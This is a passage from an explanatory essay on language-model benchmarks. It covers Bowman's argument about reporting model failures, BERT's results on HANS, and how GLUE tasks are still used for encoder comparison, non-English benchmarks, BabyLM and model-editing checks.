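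Bowman thinks such claims do harm. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, even when they later warn, correctly, that it is biased. Society will also be badly prepared for capable systems if experts keep describing them as incapable. Bowman asks anyone who reports a failure to state which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

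By this rule, BERT's scores on HANS are evidence against BERT's inference ability and against treating MNLI scores as a measure of that ability. They aren't evidence against GPT-4, which did well on the word-overlap items. A narrow test is weak evidence for or against a general ability, and Bowman agrees with Raji and colleagues on more than their papers' titles suggest.

### What people still use GLUE for

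Few developers of leading models still report GLUE scores, but the tasks remain in use for other purposes, and the evidence supports some of these uses better than others.

GLUE scores are most useful for their original purpose, comparing encoders. Someone who needs a model to sort customer reviews can reasonably start with the encoders that do well on SST-2, and if their lead is large, this will probably be a good choice. The GLUE average is less useful here than the score on the most similar task, and neither can replace a test on a few hundred of the reviews they need to sort.

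Researchers have also built GLUE-style benchmarks for other languages, which allow the same kind of comparison and might be the only standard tests in a language. But the best overall score in *DUMB*, a Dutch benchmark, came from an English version of DeBERTa, ahead of models pretrained on Dutch. Though that result may help a developer who only wants the highest score on these tasks, it makes the average very hard to interpret as a measure of how well a model knows Dutch.

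BabyLM, a contest for models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters, uses tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE alongside grammar tests. Zhang and colleagues' curves suggest that, at 10 million to 100 million words, grammar tests should separate the models well but most SuperGLUE tasks should not. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) reports results largely consistent with this. Small models with and without a built-in parser scored similarly on most of the tasks, and all of them heavily favoured one answer on the Winograd puzzles. The parser may have made no difference to understanding, but these tasks were unlikely to show a difference if there was one.

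GLUE scores are least convincing as a measure of general ability in model editing, where researchers alter some of a language model's weights to change particular facts. Papers from 2026 still use a few GLUE tasks to check that the model's general abilities have survived. A sharp fall in the scores is good evidence of damage, but stable scores rule out little more than a serious collapse, since versions of BERT with almost the same MNLI accuracy can treat word order very differently. An edit could cause such a change without affecting the GLUE scores, so researchers who want to claim that nothing else has changed should at least add tests in which word order and negation decide the answer.
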